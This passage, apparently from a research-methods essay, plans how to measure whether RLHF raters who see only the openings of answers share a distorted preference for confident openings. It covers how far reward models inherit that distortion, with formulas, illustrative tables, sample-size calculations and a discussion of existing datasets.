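In the second row, partial-view and full-view raters differ by 61 points, but the partial-view raters' mistaken belief accounts for only 19 of those points. Information loss averages zero over pairs with the same openings because the best prediction is too high for some pairs and too low for others. The average view effect therefore equals the average distortion in natural pairs, but not in constructed ones.

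To estimate $m_j$, researchers can train a model to predict full-view labels from the openings alone, then apply it to new prompts. If the model misses something that raters can see, such as a reference to an outdated law, their sensible use of that clue will count as distortion. Researchers can check for this by adding the partial-view labels as an input. If the model already captures everything useful in the openings, these labels should not improve its predictions of the full-view labels.

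Even perfectly informed raters would show a nonzero distortion. In the example, they would choose the confident answer 55.0% of the time, while the best prediction is 53.8%, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. A distortion of about one percentage point is therefore not evidence of a mistaken belief.

A more serious problem is that full-view labels can be wrong. If no full-view rater notices the repealed statute in an answer's ending, the error doesn't count against the answer, and the labels are a poor standard. Experts should therefore check the endings of the test pairs, and some full-view raters should see the confirmed errors marked.

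Showing the same people the openings first and the full answers later would not be a good substitute for random groups. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Nearly a third of choices could therefore change even if people saw the same text both times.

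The amount of text can also affect agreement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automated judges with a human annotator. The three judges with the highest overall agreement disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers, 18–19% of long complete answers, and 20–23% of truncated answers, so the disagreement on truncated answers may be due more to length than to truncation. Similarly, if full-view raters agree less with one another than partial-view raters do, the reason may be that they had more to read. Varying the length of the visible part while keeping the total length fixed would help to separate the effect of reading more text from the effect of seeing the whole output.

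### Measuring whether raters share the error

Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if rater $i$ chooses the confident answer in pair $j$, and 0 otherwise. The rater's remaining error is $e_{ij} = y_{ij} - m_j$. Sharedness is the correlation between the errors of different raters $i$ and $k$ on the same pair:

$$S = \frac{\text{average of } e_{ij}\,e_{kj}}{\text{average of } e_{ij}^2}$$

Unlike an ordinary correlation, this formula doesn't subtract the average error first. Every pair in the table has the same 19-point distortion, so subtracting the average would remove all of it. The ordinary correlation would then be zero, even though all the raters hold the same mistaken belief.

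The formula above gives a sharedness of only 0.16 in the example, even though the raters have identical beliefs, because each label is a single noisy choice. The raters' estimates of how likely the hidden part is to be sound are probably less noisy, so researchers should calculate sharedness for those as well.

Researchers must measure errors from the best prediction, not from the full-view result for each pair, because raters who see the same misleading opening tend to err together whatever they believe. With the full-view results as the baseline, perfectly informed raters would have a sharedness of 0.21, which is higher than the correct figure for misinformed raters.

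### The inheritance ratio

To measure inheritance, researchers need test pairs in which both answers have the same ending and differ only in the confidence of their openings. If a share $p$ of choices goes to the confident answer, the weight of the cue is the log-odds, $w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Inheritance is the difference in this weight between the two reward models, divided by the difference between the two sets of labels:

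$$I = \frac{w^{\text{model}}_{\text{partial}} - w^{\text{model}}_{\text{full}}}{w^{\text{labels}}_{\text{partial}} - w^{\text{labels}}_{\text{full}}}$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Weight of a confident opening | Partial view | Full view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the labels | 0.90 (71% of choices) | 0.30 (57%) | 0.60 |
| In the reward models | 0.80 (69%) | 0.35 (59%) | 0.45 |

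Inheritance is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, so the reward model learned three quarters of the change that the partial view made to the labels. A value of 0 would mean it learned none of the change, and a value above 1 would mean it amplified the change.

Both copies of the language model start with the same associations, formed before training on any labels. Subtracting the full-view weights also cancels out these associations if they add the same amount to both reward models.

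Some of the 0.60 may come from raters' sensible guesses about the ending they weren't shown. The ratio therefore measures how much of the partial view's effect the reward model learns, and the distortion measure is needed to tell how much of that effect is a mistake. Even sensible guesses can become a problem when the reward model learns them, because its input includes the ending.

The ratio can also be very imprecise. If each of the four weights has an independent standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval for inheritance runs from about 0.46 to 1.04. If the labels differed by only 0.10 and the reward models by 0.075, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would run from about −1 to 2.5. Researchers should publish the two differences along with the ratio.

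The ratio doesn't measure how much harm the reward model could do, because it uses pairs with identical endings. Researchers would need pairs whose endings contradict their openings to measure that. Suppose the partial-view reward model ignores endings, while the full-view one gives a sound ending 2 points. When a confident answer relies on the repealed statute and a hesitant one is correct, the partial-view model gives the confident answer a 69% chance of being preferred, compared with 16% for the full-view model.

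### Training the reward models

Both reward models should start from the same language model and use the same prompts, responses and training settings. Wang and colleagues matched their data in a similar way to compare two methods of training reward models. They pointed out that differences in prompts and responses would otherwise obscure the effect of the method.

Training results vary by chance, for example with the order of the examples, so researchers should repeat training with several random seeds. They should also split the full-view group randomly in half and train one model on each half's labels. These two models can differ only by chance, so a difference between the views should be larger than the gap between them before researchers attribute it to the view.

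The researchers should not remove pairs on which raters disagree. Wang and colleagues removed such pairs and dropped outlying ratings, and a standard measure of agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Such filtering may be useful for ordinary training, but in this study it would remove many of the pairs on which some raters avoided the common mistake.

It would be worth varying what the reward models read as well as which labels they learn from.

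| Labels | Reads the complete answers | Reads only the openings |
|---|---|---|
| Full view | Baseline for inheritance | Best prediction from the visible text |
| Partial view | Ordinary training on partial-view labels | Reads the same text as the raters |

Lang and Forré suggest the bottom-right combination for raters who understand what they see as well as the reward model does. It prevents the reward model from crediting or penalising text that no rater saw, but it doesn't correct the raters' mistaken beliefs. The reward model's scores would therefore still favour confident openings too much.

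### Putting the weights on one scale

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. Only differences between scores matter, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, and even these have no fixed scale when the goal is to pick the best answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly for that purpose. If one model's score gaps are all twice as large as another's, both models always choose the same answer, even though a confident opening appears to count twice as much in the first.

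Researchers can solve this by converting score differences $\Delta r$ into probabilities $\sigma(\Delta r / T)$. They choose $T$ separately for each reward model, so that its probabilities match new labels from the group it was trained on. The average probability on the test pairs then gives a weight on the same scale as the weight in the labels.

Reber and colleagues instead divide a feature's average effect by the standard deviation of the scores. This allows comparisons between reward models, but here it could make equal effects look different. Suppose confidence adds 0.8 points in both models, but the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the partial-view model and 1.6 in the full-view model, because the full-view model also responds to endings. The standardised effects would then be 0.8 and 0.5.

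The labels can have a similar problem, so the two answers in each test pair need the same ending. Mood's *Logistic Regression* shows that leaving out a variable that affects the outcome shrinks the other estimates, even if the variables are unrelated. In her simulations, the average estimate for a variable with a true weight of 1 was 0.84 when she omitted another variable of equal strength, and 0.61 when she omitted one twice as strong.

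Suppose every rater gives a confident opening a weight of 0.9, whether they see the full output or only part of it. If the endings vary at random and a sound one is worth 2 points, full-view raters choose the confident answer only 65% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.64. This drop looks like an effect of seeing the full output, even though both groups value confidence equally.

### How many judgements the study needs

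Suppose researchers want to detect a change in the preference rate from $p_1 = 50\%$ in the full view to $p_2 = 60\%$ in the partial view. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With $\bar p$ as the average of the two rates, each group needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 390$$

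independent judgements. Judgements of the same pair are not fully independent, because some pairs favour the confident answer more than others do. The design effect, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, corrects for this. With $k$ judgements per pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number rises by a factor of

$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With five judgements per pair and a correlation of 0.1 between judgements of the same pair, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1.4, so each group needs about 540 judgements spread over 108 pairs. This estimate is somewhat cautious, because both groups judge the same pairs and part of the variation between pairs cancels out when the groups are compared.

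Judgements by the same rater are also correlated, and here the effect doesn't cancel out because each rater sees only one view. If the correlation within raters is 0.05 and each judges 20 pairs, the factor rises by about 0.95 (19 × 0.05), and each group needs about 910 judgements. With five pairs per rater, each group needs only about 620 judgements, but from 124 raters instead of 46. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also finds that a study's power depends on the number of annotators as well as the number of judgements.

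Ignoring raters' identities can make a result look stronger than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons of two models using a dataset in which the same 123 people had rated 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.045 when the simulation kept track of raters across conversations and 0.019 when it did not.

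The correlation matters even more when large groups of raters share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. This raises the standard error of a preference rate near 50% from 1.6 to 7.2 points. Correlation doesn't change the size of a shift, but the larger standard error could easily hide it. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from conditions that shift choices by 15 points, the overall rate moves by only 3 points. These values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured such correlations among RLHF raters. Recruiting from several vendors or platforms would still be sensible.

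With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between more pairs and more judgements of each pair. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) favours more items for ranking systems reliably. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that the better choice depends on the measure. The test pairs in this study need several judgements each, because testing whether raters share the distortion requires comparing them on the same pair. Each training pair probably needs only one judgement per view.

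Training labels would account for most of the cost. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 pairs, and labelling that many once in each view would take about 13,500 judgements, far more than the test pairs require.

### What existing datasets can reveal

Using existing labels would be much cheaper, but most datasets lack the necessary records. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, researchers typically get the prompt, the responses and the label, often with timestamps. They can't rely on getting rater identities, and they usually lack information about workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on stress, so they don't discuss what raters saw. Without a record of the display and of what raters read, nobody can tell which text was hidden.

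Existing labels can show whether raters tend to prefer responses with confident openings, but not why. Experts could measure how often openings mislead by checking the hidden text for errors, though this wouldn't reveal what raters expected that text to contain.

Response times are a poor substitute for a record of what annotators read. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to estimate how strongly annotators prefer a response, but warns that annotators may skim or skip parts of longer texts. A long response time could mean careful reading or hesitation over a few sentences. Researchers could use PreferRead to check whether annotators who read less of a response rely more on its opening. But those annotators chose when to stop, perhaps because the opening had already convinced them.

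If an interface folded answers beyond a certain length and its developers published that limit, researchers may be able to use it as a natural experiment by comparing answers just under and just over the limit. If confident openings suddenly counted for more in the ratings above the limit, that would be good evidence that hiding text affects raters, because length alone should have a more gradual effect.

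*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* contains the closest existing analysis to the inheritance ratio. It correlates each feature with the training labels, with reward models' choices and with new human judgements. But it has no second set of training labels for the same pairs, so it can't show how different labels would have changed the reward models.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to start from finished models instead. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Their audit would give models 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic, lonely, neutral and borderline safety topics, and test whether validating language increases specifically on the distressing ones. For a pilot, they chose three versions of Tulu 3 8B from successive stages of training. They report no rater experiment or pilot results, and state that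 the audit alone could not show that raters' stress caused the pattern.

A similar audit for partial views could look for models whose answers begin better than they end. It would have the same weakness, since a model might write such answers only because long answers are hard to finish well.

A reward model trained on partial-view labels may predict new labels from the same raters very well because it has learned their bias. Researchers should also test it against full-view labels and expert checks.

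### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Partial-view raters probably aren't inferring much about the hidden part if they choose the same answers whether researchers ask them to judge the whole answer or only the opening, and if the openings don't affect their estimates of the hidden part. A partial view could still make their labels worse, but only because they lack information.

If the raters' choices match the best prediction from the visible text, they are inferring well and there is no distortion to correct. Their labels would still lack information from the hidden text.

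Large individual errors that point in different directions would be evidence against a shared implicit theory. More labels would help in that case, because the errors would largely cancel out. If the labels do contain a shared distortion but both reward models give confident openings the same weight, the distortion has not carried over from the labels to the reward models.

A small view effect is harder to interpret because the openings may be enough to judge by, or full-view raters may have stopped reading after two paragraphs. The constructed pairs can distinguish these explanations. Raters who read to the end should change their choices when a sound ending replaces an obviously flawed one. If the full-view raters' choices don't change, the study has not really compared two views.

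Finding no significant difference is weak evidence against the hypothesis unless the study is large enough. With 390 independent judgements per group, researchers would detect a true change from 50% to 55% only about 29% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, they would need about 1,565 judgements per group. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that a common design for evaluating text, in which three workers rate each of 100 items, can usually detect only large effects. Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice, and count a result against the hypothesis only if the confidence interval excludes effects that large.
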